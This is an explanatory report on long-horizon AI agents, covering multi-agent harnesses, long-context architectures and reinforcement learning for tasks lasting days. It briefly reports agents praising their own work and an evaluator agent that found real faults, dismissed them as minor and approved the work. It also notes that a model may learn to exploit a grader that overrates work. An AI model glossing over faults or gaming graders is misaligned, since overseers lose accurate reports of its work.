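*Anthropic Context Engineering* illustrates note-taking with Claude playing the video game Pokémon. Claude kept tallies over thousands of game steps and listed its objectives, the regions it had explored and the tactics that worked in battle. One note tracked 1,234 steps of training, according to Claude-Mem. The harness gave Claude a place to write these notes, and Claude continued from them when the harness cleared its context. Claude didn't have to keep track of everything itself, since the game stores the player's position, items and team. This evidence is anecdotal, because there is no comparison with a run in which Claude couldn't take notes.

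Anthropic's post on long-running apps compares one agent working alone with a team of three. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and got the same one-sentence request for a program to design retro video games. The lone agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. In the team, a planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten rounds of work, a builder wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the program like a user. The team's program produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

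The evaluator was separate because agents tend to praise their own work. It needed several rounds of tuning because in early runs it found real faults, then explained them away as minor and approved the work.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the division into rounds, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours. The whole run took about four hours, cost $124, and produced a music studio that works in a browser. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a record button that didn't record anything. The newer model could therefore keep to the plan without the harness dividing up the work, but it still needed a separate evaluator to check the result. Gemini 4 Argon worked for weeks on Chrome, a much larger project, but a team of engineers was involved throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the agents did by themselves.

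### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest team so far, of about 10,000 agents, worked on mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for some 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the speed of such a flow can become infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. The agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them.

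The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced around 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent. Unless the internal model's window is far larger than GPT-6 Astra's, no agent could have held even its own output, let alone that of the other 9,999. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the tokens would have cost $6.5 million.

OpenAI's staff did some of the work that a harness does elsewhere. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to start from. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has also questioned whether OpenAI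 got its direction from his work with Levent Alpöge, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to teams of agents with small context windows. Once one agent has proved an intermediate result, the others can use its statement, which may be two lines long, without rereading the proof. A two-line summary of a meeting or a video cannot replace the original as safely.

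Wrong results can also be detected. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Scientific American, this "all but guarantees its correctness". Such a check makes many attempts worthwhile. If each of 100 independent groups has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But if one group is right, 99 are wrong, and the checker lets through one wrong answer in a hundred, about half of the answers it approves are wrong. A checker that is right only nine times in ten would approve about ten wrong answers alongside the correct one.

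### Jobs that don't divide

Some jobs are one long sequence of steps. Ten thousand agents can attempt the 300-move maze, but any agent that gets through still has to make 300 moves in a row. An agent can carry on in a new window if a short note captures the state, as its position does in a maze. This works less well if the next step depends on details from throughout the agent's history.

In other jobs, the parts have to fit together. *Context Engineering* reports a warning from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that sub-agents should avoid making decisions because these may conflict. For example, if one sub-agent designs a website's booking form and another designs its database, one may store dates with the month first and the other with the day first. Both parts would pass their own tests, and the lead agent sees only a short summary of each, so the error could go unnoticed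 until a guest arrives on the wrong day.

Models can also divide a problem in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues tested recursive calls on long reasoning problems made up of smaller ones that depend on each other. GPT-5.2's score rose from 37% to 93% on chess and from 54% to 87% on logic, but fell from 26% to 6% on mathematics and from 40% to 11% on computer science. The last two scores recovered to 32% and 46% when the model was told how to break the problems up, so those problems could be divided, but the model needed hints to do it.

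Jobs may be hardest for a team of agents when nobody can quickly tell whether a part of the work is good. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invent and run five real businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser and the ability to start sub-agents. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude's five businesses made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 each, according to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

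Three days is too short to judge a business, and most human founders would have lost money too. But the ranking shows how hard it was to learn what people wanted, since the model that did best by the official measure had spent the least on finding out. The agents could start as many helpers as they liked, but no helper could test whether people wanted a same-day funeral programme or a letter from Santa. Only customers could tell them that, and they took days to answer, if they answered at all.

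## Could a different model design remember months of experience?

A harness can only manage what enters the window, so some researchers change the model itself to store a long history in less memory. DeepSeek's newest design could store ten billion tokens in one GB200 rack instead of 234, though it has been built for only a million tokens. Other designs compress the past into a fixed-size memory. These work in the largest open models, but only alongside ordinary attention, because on their own they lose exact details. Writing experience into the model's weights comes closest to what people mean by learning, but the published results come from small models reading about a day's worth of text.

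### Keep every token but read only a few

In sparse attention, the model stores keys and values for the whole text, but each new token uses only a small subset of them. A component called an indexer first gives every stored entry a rough score, which takes little compute. The model then applies full attention only to the entries with the best scores.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen team, 2026) describes one version. The indexer averages the keys of every four neighbouring tokens into a block, scores the blocks and selects up to 512 of them, or 2,048 tokens. With a million tokens in the window, each new token requires 250,000 quick comparisons and about 2,000 full ones, instead of a million full ones. At that length, this attention ran 7.6 times as fast as ordinary attention when the model was reading input, and 4.9 times as fast when it was producing output.

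Ignoring 99.8% of the text did little harm to recall. On the eight-needle MRCR test, the model scored 96.0% at 128,000 tokens with sparse attention and 97.1% with full attention. At a million tokens, sparse attention scored higher, 26.4% to 20.7%. Dilution may explain that lead, because a selected relevant token competes with about 2,000 others instead of a million. Both versions did badly beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of the training texts at this stage, so sparse selection is unlikely to be the cause.

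Sparse attention by itself saves computation but not memory. Any token could be relevant to a later query, so the model has to keep them all. *LeanSparse* (2026) moves the keys and values to the server's ordinary memory and leaves only the indexer's keys on the AI chip. This frees space in the most expensive memory but doesn't reduce the total amount of stored data.

To save memory, a developer has to make the entries fewer or smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges them. Some layers combine every few tokens into one entry and read only a selection of the merged entries, while others combine every 128 tokens and read all the merged entries. Every layer also reads the most recent tokens unmerged. At a million tokens, the large version of V4 needs 27% as much computation per new token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, which already used sparse attention.

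*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, reduces memory use further by sharing one set of entries across several layers and storing most of the numbers in about four bits each. It uses 890 bytes per token, about 370 times less than the 327,680 bytes for Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI's year of text would take 31 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100 chip, and ten billion tokens would take 8.9 terabytes.

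The computation per new token also grows slowly, rising by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. But at least one indexer still scans everything in the window. If that scan accounts for the whole increase, each new token would take about ten times the work with a year of text in the window, and about 2,500 times with ten billion tokens. At that length, computation would be a bigger obstacle than memory unless the indexer could also skip most of the earlier tokens.

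### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Each attention head keeps a single table of numbers, the state *S*, and updates it at every token. In the simplest form, the model multiplies the token's key *k* by its value *v* to make a small table and adds this to the state:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k* *v*ᵀ

To read from the memory, the model multiplies the state by a query. If the query matches an earlier key, the result is close to the value stored with that key. Each token takes the same amount of computation whether the model has processed a thousand tokens or a billion.

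Plain addition goes wrong when a fact changes. Suppose the state returns 4 for some key and the value should now be 7. Adding the new entry makes the state return 11. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen's models, adds only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns:

*S*ₜ = *S*′ + *β* *k* (*v* − *S*′ᵀ*k*)ᵀ, where *S*′ = *α* *S*ₜ₋₁

Here *β* sets how much of the correction the model makes, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. With a full correction and no fading, the state now returns 7. The model computes *α* and *β* from each token, so it can learn during training what to keep.

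Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in its model Kimi Linear, lets each row of the table fade at its own rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. State-space models such as Mamba 2 come from a different line of research, but they also update a fixed-size state at every token.

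A fixed-size state limits how much a model can remember, however good its update rule. A state of *b* bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. There are more than 2ᵇ possible texts longer than *b* bits, so at least two of them must leave the model in the same state. From then on the model treats them identically, so it can't reproduce both. For a random text of *N* bits, the chance of an exact copy is at most 2ᵇ⁻ᴺ, or about one in a thousand when the text is ten bits longer than the state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that every model with a fixed-size state has this weakness and that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers also did far better than fixed-state models at copying and retrieval.

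The limit is less severe for text than it sounds. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that each head's state in Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest large model, is a table of 128 by 128 numbers. An ordinary head of that width would fill the same space with the keys and values of 64 tokens. K3 has 69 layers of this kind. If each had 64 heads and stored 16 bits per number, the whole state would hold about 1.2 billion bits. English carries roughly four bits per token, so a perfect compressor could fit about eight years of text, by Epoch AI's measure, into that space. The same space would hold less than four minutes of HD video at a streaming service's five megabits a second.

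### Why hybrids keep some full attention

Real models lose details long before they reach this limit. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, hid a short pass key in texts of different lengths and asked models with three billion parameters to find it. Their Gated DeltaNet model also had sliding-window layers, which apply ordinary attention to only the last 8,000 tokens. The hybrid in the table has five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer, and no linear attention.

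| Length of text | Share inside the 8,000-token window | Gated DeltaNet and window | Hybrid with full attention | Full attention throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 88% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 69% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 7% | 21% | 99% |

The Gated DeltaNet scores match the share of the text inside the window almost exactly. The model apparently found the key when it was still in the window and hardly ever otherwise, so the fixed-size state contributed almost nothing. A pass key takes only a few dozen bits, so lack of space can't be the reason. As with Alice's ring, the information to keep had to be selected before the question arrived, but this time the selection happened inside the model. The model dropped the key because it looked like an irrelevant string of characters.

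Developers therefore mix the two kinds of layer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three teams independently settled on three linear layers for every full-attention layer. An equal split makes the cache needlessly large, and a ratio of seven linear layers to one hurts the model's recall. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers for Kimi K3.

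On ordinary tasks, the linear layers improve performance as well as efficiency. The Qwen team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model, and the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for the version with full attention in every layer. However, these benchmarks don't test memory over long texts.

Because these models keep some full attention, their cache still grows, at about a quarter of the usual rate. A quarter of 3.3 petabytes is still more than 800 terabytes. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that some recent models combine linear layers with sliding windows instead, which keeps memory constant, but the pass-key results show that this is risky. The Qwen team combined all these ideas by making the remaining quarter of the layers sparse.

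Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that hybrids work at scale. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token window, and Kimi (2026) ranks it just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, using the full window without compaction. How much the fixed-size memory contributed to this result is unclear, because the 24 full-attention layers can still look up any token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that K3's technical report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of where the model's attention goes.

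Kimi also mentions that linear attention doesn't fit the usual way of reusing a cache between calls. With a KV cache, a harness that goes back to an earlier point can drop the later entries. Linear attention keeps a state that mixes everything together, so the provider can go back only to points where it saved a copy. Moonshot had to write new software for this. Reusing the cache matters for long agent runs because K3's fresh input costs ten times as much as cached input.

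### Learning while reading

Test-time training stores what a model reads in some of its weights. In the simplest form, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, as it did in its original training, and then adjusts the weights to make that prediction better:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η* ∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

Here *ℓ*ₜ measures how wrong the prediction of token *t* was, ∇*ℓ*ₜ is the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest, and *η* is the step size. After many steps, the weights contain a compressed trace of the text.

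An older variant trains a small network inside a layer to return each token's value when given its key. If that network is a single table of numbers, the training step is the correction rule of Gated DeltaNet without the fading. Linear attention is therefore a simple kind of learning while reading, and test-time training extends it to larger and more flexible memories. *Titans* (2025) uses a deeper network as its memory and reports working with more than two million tokens. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a whole model as a set of memories that update at different rates, and builds a model called Hope on this principle.

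Tandon and colleagues update part of the main network instead of a small added one. Their model reads with an 8,000-token sliding window and takes one training step for every thousand tokens, changing only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. In a toy version without attention, switching on this kind of learning in a finished model barely improved predictions. It worked nearly as well as full attention once the researchers chose the starting weights for how well the model would predict after its updates rather than before them.

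This model, with three billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of text, predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention and read the text 2.7 times as fast. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 fell behind full attention at that length. But most of this model's advantage over full attention came from early in the text, including the first thousand tokens, before it had made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights did better because they had to suit only the text immediately ahead. Near the end of the text, where memory should matter most, the two models predicted almost equally well.

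On the pass-key test, the model did no better than Gated DeltaNet. It found the key 46% of the time in 16,000 tokens and 6% of the time in 128,000, again about the share of the text that fit in its window. So it had stored enough about a book's subject and style to predict the next word well, but not a specific string that appeared once. Training on texts of 8,000 tokens also took 3.4 times as long as for an ordinary transformer.

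### Forgetting, and weights for every user

A network can lose what it learned before when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a linear memory returns 4 for one key and 2 for another, and the two keys overlap by half. Correcting the second answer from 2 to 10 adds 8 to it but also adds 4 to the first, which becomes 8 even though the new information didn't concern the first key. *Nested Learning* describes forgetting as "a natural consequence of compression", since a network of limited size has to discard something to make room.

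Researchers can reduce forgetting by protecting part of the network. Tandon and colleagues give each updated block a second set of weights that never changes, to preserve what the model learned in its original training. This protects general knowledge such as grammar, but it doesn't help the model keep what it read last month when it reads something new today.

The experiments have hardly tested memory over months. At Epoch AI's rate for reading and thinking, 128,000 tokens is a little more than one working day. Many systems also start afresh with each new input. *LongVU-TTT* (2026), for example, resets its changing weights at the start of every video. Full continual learning would require an agent to keep its changes for months and still do well on the tasks it could do at the start.

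If each user's experience changed the weights, a provider would also have to run a slightly different model for each user. Tandon and colleagues update 88 million of a model's 760 million weights, or 12%, so users could share only the rest. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 12% would be eight billion weights, or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing separate copies of those weights for a hundred users would take 1.6 terabytes, more than the fast memory of a server with eight B200 chips.

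Personal weights also create problems that notes do not. A user who wants the agent to forget a former client can delete a file of notes, but nobody can easily find and remove one client from eight billion weights. When the developer releases a better model, the old changes won't fit it, and the agent would have to learn from the original records again. After the first week, no customer would be using the version that the developer tested for safety.

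### Results on video

A compressed memory should be especially useful for video, where keeping everything takes so many computing resources. In *StreamTTT*, Chen, Zhong and Shou (2026) built a four-billion-parameter model that keeps the last 4,000 tokens of a video in an ordinary cache and stores everything older in weights that change as the video plays. On OVO-Bench, a test about live video, it scored 59.9 out of 100 on questions about earlier events. SimpleStream, a system of the same size without a long-term memory, scored 54.6, and people scored 92.3.

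SimpleStream receives only the last 16 frames, or about 16 seconds, so more than half of the questions about the past seem to need little memory. StreamTTT had extra training on questions of this kind and received two frames a second instead of one, so the changing weights probably contributed at most the 5.3-point difference.

LatentStream, a system from several Chinese and Singaporean institutions, did about as well without changing any weights, according to 科技行者's *让AI看视频时不再健忘* (2026). It keeps a compressed store of the video and a small set of adjustable vectors that the model reads as if they were tokens. When a question arrives, the system retrieves relevant pieces of the store and adjusts the vectors over several rounds to make the model more confident in its answer. On the questions about earlier events, it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 44.7 to 60.0.

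Adjusting the retrieved vectors seems to help. The overall OVO-Bench score was 64.2 with the adjusted vectors, compared with 59.7 when the retrieved pieces were pasted straight into the context. But a confident model can still be wrong, and the system can only retrieve what its compressed store has kept. LongVU-TTT has a similar limit, since its changing weights help the model interpret the current frame but aren't meant to store individual earlier ones. None of these systems could be relied on to find the ring on the windowsill.

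### Caches trained in advance

A model normally builds a KV cache by processing a text once, but a developer can instead train a much smaller cache. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts the cache's keys and values until the model answers questions about the text as if the full text were in its context. A company could train one cache on its manuals and start every employee's conversation from it.

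A trained cache avoids some of the problems with personal weights. All users share one model, and a provider can load or remove the cache as easily as an ordinary one. But the cache still works with only one version of the model, and it can lose details that the training questions didn't cover. If the record changed every minute, the cache would also need constant retraining. Epoch AI suggests that such a cache might hold practical know-how better than a written summary does, but offers no experiment to support this. LatentStream's adjustable vectors are a related idea, though the system trains them for one question at a time.

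### How much room would months take up?

The next table compares the memory each design would need for one user. The second row is for a hypothetical version of Llama 3 70B in which three quarters of the layers use linear attention. The last two rows use the estimates above for personal weights and for a state like K3's.

| Design | A million tokens | A year of text (35 million) | 231 days of video (10 billion) |
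|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, Llama 3 70B | 328 GB | 11.5 TB | 3.3 PB |
| Full attention in one layer of four | 82 GB | 2.9 TB | 820 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 GB | 31 GB | 8.9 TB |
| Personal weights in a 70-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Fixed-size state alone | 0.15 GB | 0.15 GB | 0.15 GB |

DeepSeek's cache takes up less space than the personal weights until the history reaches about 18 million tokens, or half a year of text. Until then, saving space is little reason to accept the poor recall of a compressed memory. For months of video, the fixed-size designs clearly take up less space, but the evidence that they would remember anything specific is weakest for histories of that kind.

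The designs also differ in how thoroughly developers have tested them. DeepSeek has built a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses sparse attention and a compressed cache, and Moonshot has built a linear hybrid with 2.8 trillion. Both companies offer windows of a million tokens, so neither has shown that its design works over months. The test-time training results cited here come from models with three or four billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how their leading models work and may already use some of these methods.

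### Could a long enough window replace learning?

Epoch AI argues that a model might not need to change its weights to learn on the job. It counts as continual learning any case where a model keeps acting on new information, however that information is stored. Language models can already pick up a task from examples in their context, and reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes. If the context window held months of work, those corrections would stay available. An agent that learned in March that a supplier's website rejects long addresses could still use that fact in June without retraining.

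Epoch AI adds that the agent needn't keep the raw record. When idle, it could review recent work, connect it with older experience and write a better version for later use, an idea known as sleep-time compute. Developers could then use reinforcement learning to train models to make good use of what they had stored. This approach would avoid catastrophic forgetting, because adding new entries to the record doesn't alter the old ones.

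The main objection is that skill is more than recall. A person who remembers every word of a hundred piano lessons still can't play the piano. Practice changes how the player reads a score and moves, and a description leaves out many of those changes. A model with fixed weights would have to work out the skill from its record of past experience each time, and might lack the concepts to understand that record. Epoch AI's answer is to store experience in richer forms than text, such as images and trained caches.

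Reading and learning are less distinct in the mathematics of these designs than the objection suggests. Linear attention performs a small training step at every token, and Tandon and colleagues note that ordinary attention can also be derived as a form of test-time training. A model that reads a hundred worked examples may therefore be learning from them as well as looking them up. It is unknown how far this extends to skills that take a person months to acquire.

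One experiment supports the objection a little. Tandon and colleagues added test-time training to a model that already had full attention over its 8,000-token context, and its predictions improved by about 2%. The model already had access to all the text, so the improvement came from changing its weights, not from better memory. The gain was small, though, and predicting text is very different from doing a job.

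A better test would give two copies of the same model a month of records from one job. One copy would keep the records in its context window, and the other would train on them. Both would then do new tasks from that job that the records don't cover. If the first copy did as well as the second, a larger window would be enough for that kind of work.

Even then, neither copy would necessarily become good at the job. The training step in this section rewards a model for predicting what comes next in the record, and an agent's record contains its mistakes as well as its successes. A model trained to predict a bad salesman's emails, for example, will get better at writing bad sales emails. *Toward Continually Improving Long-Horizon Agents*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, proposes that agents use their failures to create practice tasks for the skills they lack. That requires some way of telling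 which attempts succeeded, and when a job takes weeks, the result may not be known until long after the decisions that mattered.

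## How can a model be trained for tasks that take days or weeks?

An agent with a perfect memory can still stop too early, skip its checks or stick with a failing plan. Developers have to correct these habits through training, mostly reinforcement learning, which gets harder as tasks get longer. The reward comes only at the end, so the training has to divide credit among thousands of actions, and a single attempt can take days or weeks. In experiments published in 2026, some models trained on attempts lasting minutes or hours improved on much longer tasks.

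### Learning to keep going

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a 106-billion-parameter model reproduce the work in machine-learning papers by writing and running the code itself. With only general training, the model stopped after an average of 115 turns and an hour and a half, too early for a larger memory to have helped much, and scored 38.6 out of 100. They then trained it to imitate thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut into overlapping pieces that fitted the model's context window. After this training, it worked for 733 turns and almost nine hours, and scored 55.9.

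Imitation requires a better model to imitate, and the developer of the best model doesn't have one. The model being trained also sees mostly situations that a good agent gets into, but a weaker agent has to recover from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from its own attempts.

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop early. Developers limit the length of each attempt during training, and only attempts that finish within the limit can earn a reward, so the model learns to finish within that length. If it continues past the limit, it is in conditions it never trained on, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

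### One reward for a week of work

Suppose an agent spends a week moving a company's payroll program to a new programming language, and a set of tests at the end gives a pass or a fail. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training compares each reward with the group's average:

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

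Here *R* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The advantage, *A*, sets how much training raises the probability of the moves in that attempt, or lowers it if *A* is negative. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if each attempt took a week.

When the model succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that this wastes 66% of groups of eight at a 5% success rate and 92% at 1%. They used groups of 24, which by the same formula lowers the waste to 29% and 79% but triples the number of attempts per group.

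### Which actions deserve the credit?

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then does everything right. GRPO penalises the dozens of good actions as much as the bad one. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, an attempt averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If 5% of attempts pass, each result carries only about 0.3 bits of information.

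Over many attempts, good habits do show up more often among the successes, but detecting this can take a lot of data. If writing a test before each edit raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, you'd need roughly 4,000 attempts with the habit and 4,000 without it to distinguish that effect from chance.

Some developers train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. If the critic's estimate of the chance of success rises from 30% before an action to 50% after it, the action gets a credit of 0.2. An action that lowers the estimate gets a negative credit, even if the attempt later succeeds. The critic also has to learn from completed attempts, so it is least reliable early in training and on kinds of work with few completed attempts.

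The agent can also help assign credit. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites the turns it considers critical whenever it summarises its context. The training compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts and gives the important ones more weight. This method did better than other training methods on search and research questions.

These estimates can still be wrong about what caused a success. Zhang points out that the direct test is to restore the exact situation before an action, try a different one, and let both versions run to the end. For an action on the first day of a week-long task, each comparison takes most of another week.

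### Fifty-two updates a year

If every update has to wait for a one-week rollout, a year allows only 52 sequential updates. Running a thousand copies in parallel would make each update more reliable by averaging over more attempts, but it would not increase the number of updates. The table excludes the time the updates take.

| Length of one rollout | Updates in a year | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
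| 12 minutes | 43,800 | 8 days |
| 4 hours | 2,190 | 5.5 months |
| 12 hours | 730 | 16 months |
| 1 week | 52 | 19 years |

A thousand updates is realistic. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained for about that many, and their method clearly outperformed GRPO only after about 400. At one update a week, that difference would have taken nearly eight years to appear.

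That delay also slows the search for better training methods. Noam Brown of OpenAI said on the Latent Space podcast (*Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, quoted by Epoch AI) that experiments are easy when a model answers instantly and much harder when it takes three hours. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need results from one before they can choose the next experiment. Brown called this perhaps the strongest argument for expecting AI progress to take a long time.

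The limit depends on the agent's clock time, though. If an agent can do a person's week of work in four hours, over 2,000 updates fit in a year. The limit matters most for tasks that involve waiting, such as running experiments, which a faster model can't speed up. In one of Liu and colleagues' paper reproductions, the agent took turns rapidly while it read and wrote code, then slowed down once it was running experiments.

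Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, applied a similar argument to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and processing images and video would add to the computation required. With a screenshot every five seconds at 2,240 tokens each, two hours of work would use 3.2 million tokens, about 25 times as many as the average software repair in Zhang's example. Patel also noted that developers lacked a large set of computer-use recordings to train on, so models would have to learn more from these long attempts.

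### Rewards along the way

A model can learn more from each attempt if the developer rewards progress as well as success. Progress is hard to measure without knowing the answer, so Hu and colleagues built their tasks starting from the answers. For one task, their software created a complete, correct set of sales records for a shop. It then damaged the records, for instance by duplicating some and deleting others, and gave the agent the damaged files to repair. Because the correct state of the data after every stage was known, the software could score unfinished work exactly.

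The reward for an attempt was

*R* = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × *Φ*

where *Φ* runs from 0 for no progress to 1 for a finished job. A stage counts only if the stages it depends on are right, and *Φ* drops if the agent destroys finished work. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so an agent can't do better by collecting partial credit than by finishing.

Hu and colleagues describe a group of eight attempts that would all have scored zero without partial credit. Two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one finished the job without submitting it. With partial credit, the model could learn from the differences between the attempts.

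They also trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, using either this partial-credit reward or a pass-or-fail one. Its average score on a separate test stayed at 25% with the pass-or-fail reward and rose to 29% with partial credit, which also needed about half the computing time per update. The share of test tasks it solved at least once in five tries rose from 6% to 11%, but the test is so small that this is about one extra task.

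This approach needs a task whose correct answer the developer can construct in advance. For more open-ended work, a developer can use a language model as the grader. Liu and colleagues had one agent write a detailed marking scheme for each research paper, based on the paper and its published code, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mark the attempts. They scored three models with this setup and with the benchmark's official grader and human-written schemes. The two setups ranked the models in the same order, but Liu's gave higher scores, with GPT-5 getting 60.7 points instead of 52.3.

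A grader that scores work too high does little harm if it overrates all work equally. But a model may learn to produce whatever the grader overrates most, and a test on three finished models can't rule that out. Epoch AI adds that checking a long piece of work takes long reasoning, so graders cost more to run as tasks get longer.

### Learning before every attempt has finished

Attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length. If seven agents finish in an hour and the eighth takes ten, a method that compares the whole group must wait nine more hours. Even without such delays, producing the attempts, called rollouts, is usually the slow part. In an experiment on software repairs, *PEARL* (2026) found that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many chips as training.

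Hou and colleagues therefore make only one attempt at each task and train on it as soon as it ends. They use a critic's prediction in place of the group average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, this method raised a small model's success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

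Training without waiting for slow attempts to finish makes their data stale, because the model keeps changing while they run. Hou and colleagues compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the agent produced it, and ignore the token in training if the two differ too much. In their mathematics training, for example, they ignored any token whose probability had fallen by more than 30%.

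With week-long tasks, a developer could stagger the starts of a thousand copies so that one finished every ten minutes, and update the model each time. That would allow far more than 52 updates a year, but the model would change a thousand times between the start and end of each attempt. The developer could give a running agent the latest weights, as Hou and colleagues do, so that its later moves came from a recent model. The plan it chose on the first day would still come from a week-old model, and the result of a better plan would take another week to arrive. Hou and colleagues tested the method on attempts of up to 300 turns, so how well it works with week-long delays is unknown.

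### Can a model practise on short tasks?

The easiest way to avoid the long wait for each training attempt is to train on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* with chains of operations on tables, training on correct examples instead of using reinforcement learning. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step chains, completed all 20 test chains of four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with sixteen. When they trained it on sixteen-step chains, it completed 17 of 20 at that length.

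The model had learned more from the short chains than those results suggest. When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table not needed for the next step, the model trained on four steps completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step chains. It could perform the steps but lost track of its place as finished tables accumulated in its context. But hiding the tables also gave the model a strong hint about what to do next, so the result doesn't show that a harness could do as well by itself.

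Better results come from methods that keep each stretch of work short even when the whole task is long. Wu and colleagues used a budget of 16,000 tokens to train a four-billion-parameter model to reason about a maths problem, write a summary of a paragraph or two, discard the reasoning and continue from the summary. On problems from the HMMT, a student mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 40% with that budget to nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. Earlier methods had stopped improving at about three or four times their training budget. Mathematics is a favourable case because short summaries lose little information.

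Liu and colleagues raised the time limit on training attempts in stages. Full paper reproductions can take over 12 hours, which they considered too long for reinforcement learning, so they cut attempts off after two hours, then four, then six, and graded whatever existed at that point. The score rose at every stage, from 55.9 to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. The later versions also had more training in total, so longer attempts may not explain the whole gain. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that raising the limit on the number of actions in training eventually stops helping. Their system sets that limit based on the length of the model's successful attempts.

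| Work | Length in training | Length in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 4 steps | 16 steps | 0 of 20 tasks completed |
| Wu and colleagues | 16,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens | 40% at the training length, nearly 70% at the longer one |
| Liu and colleagues | up to 6 hours | tasks that can take over 12 hours | score rose from 55.9 to 62.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | about 12 minutes for an agent | about 8 hours for a human expert | success rose from 4% to 10% on one test and from 9% to 14% on another |

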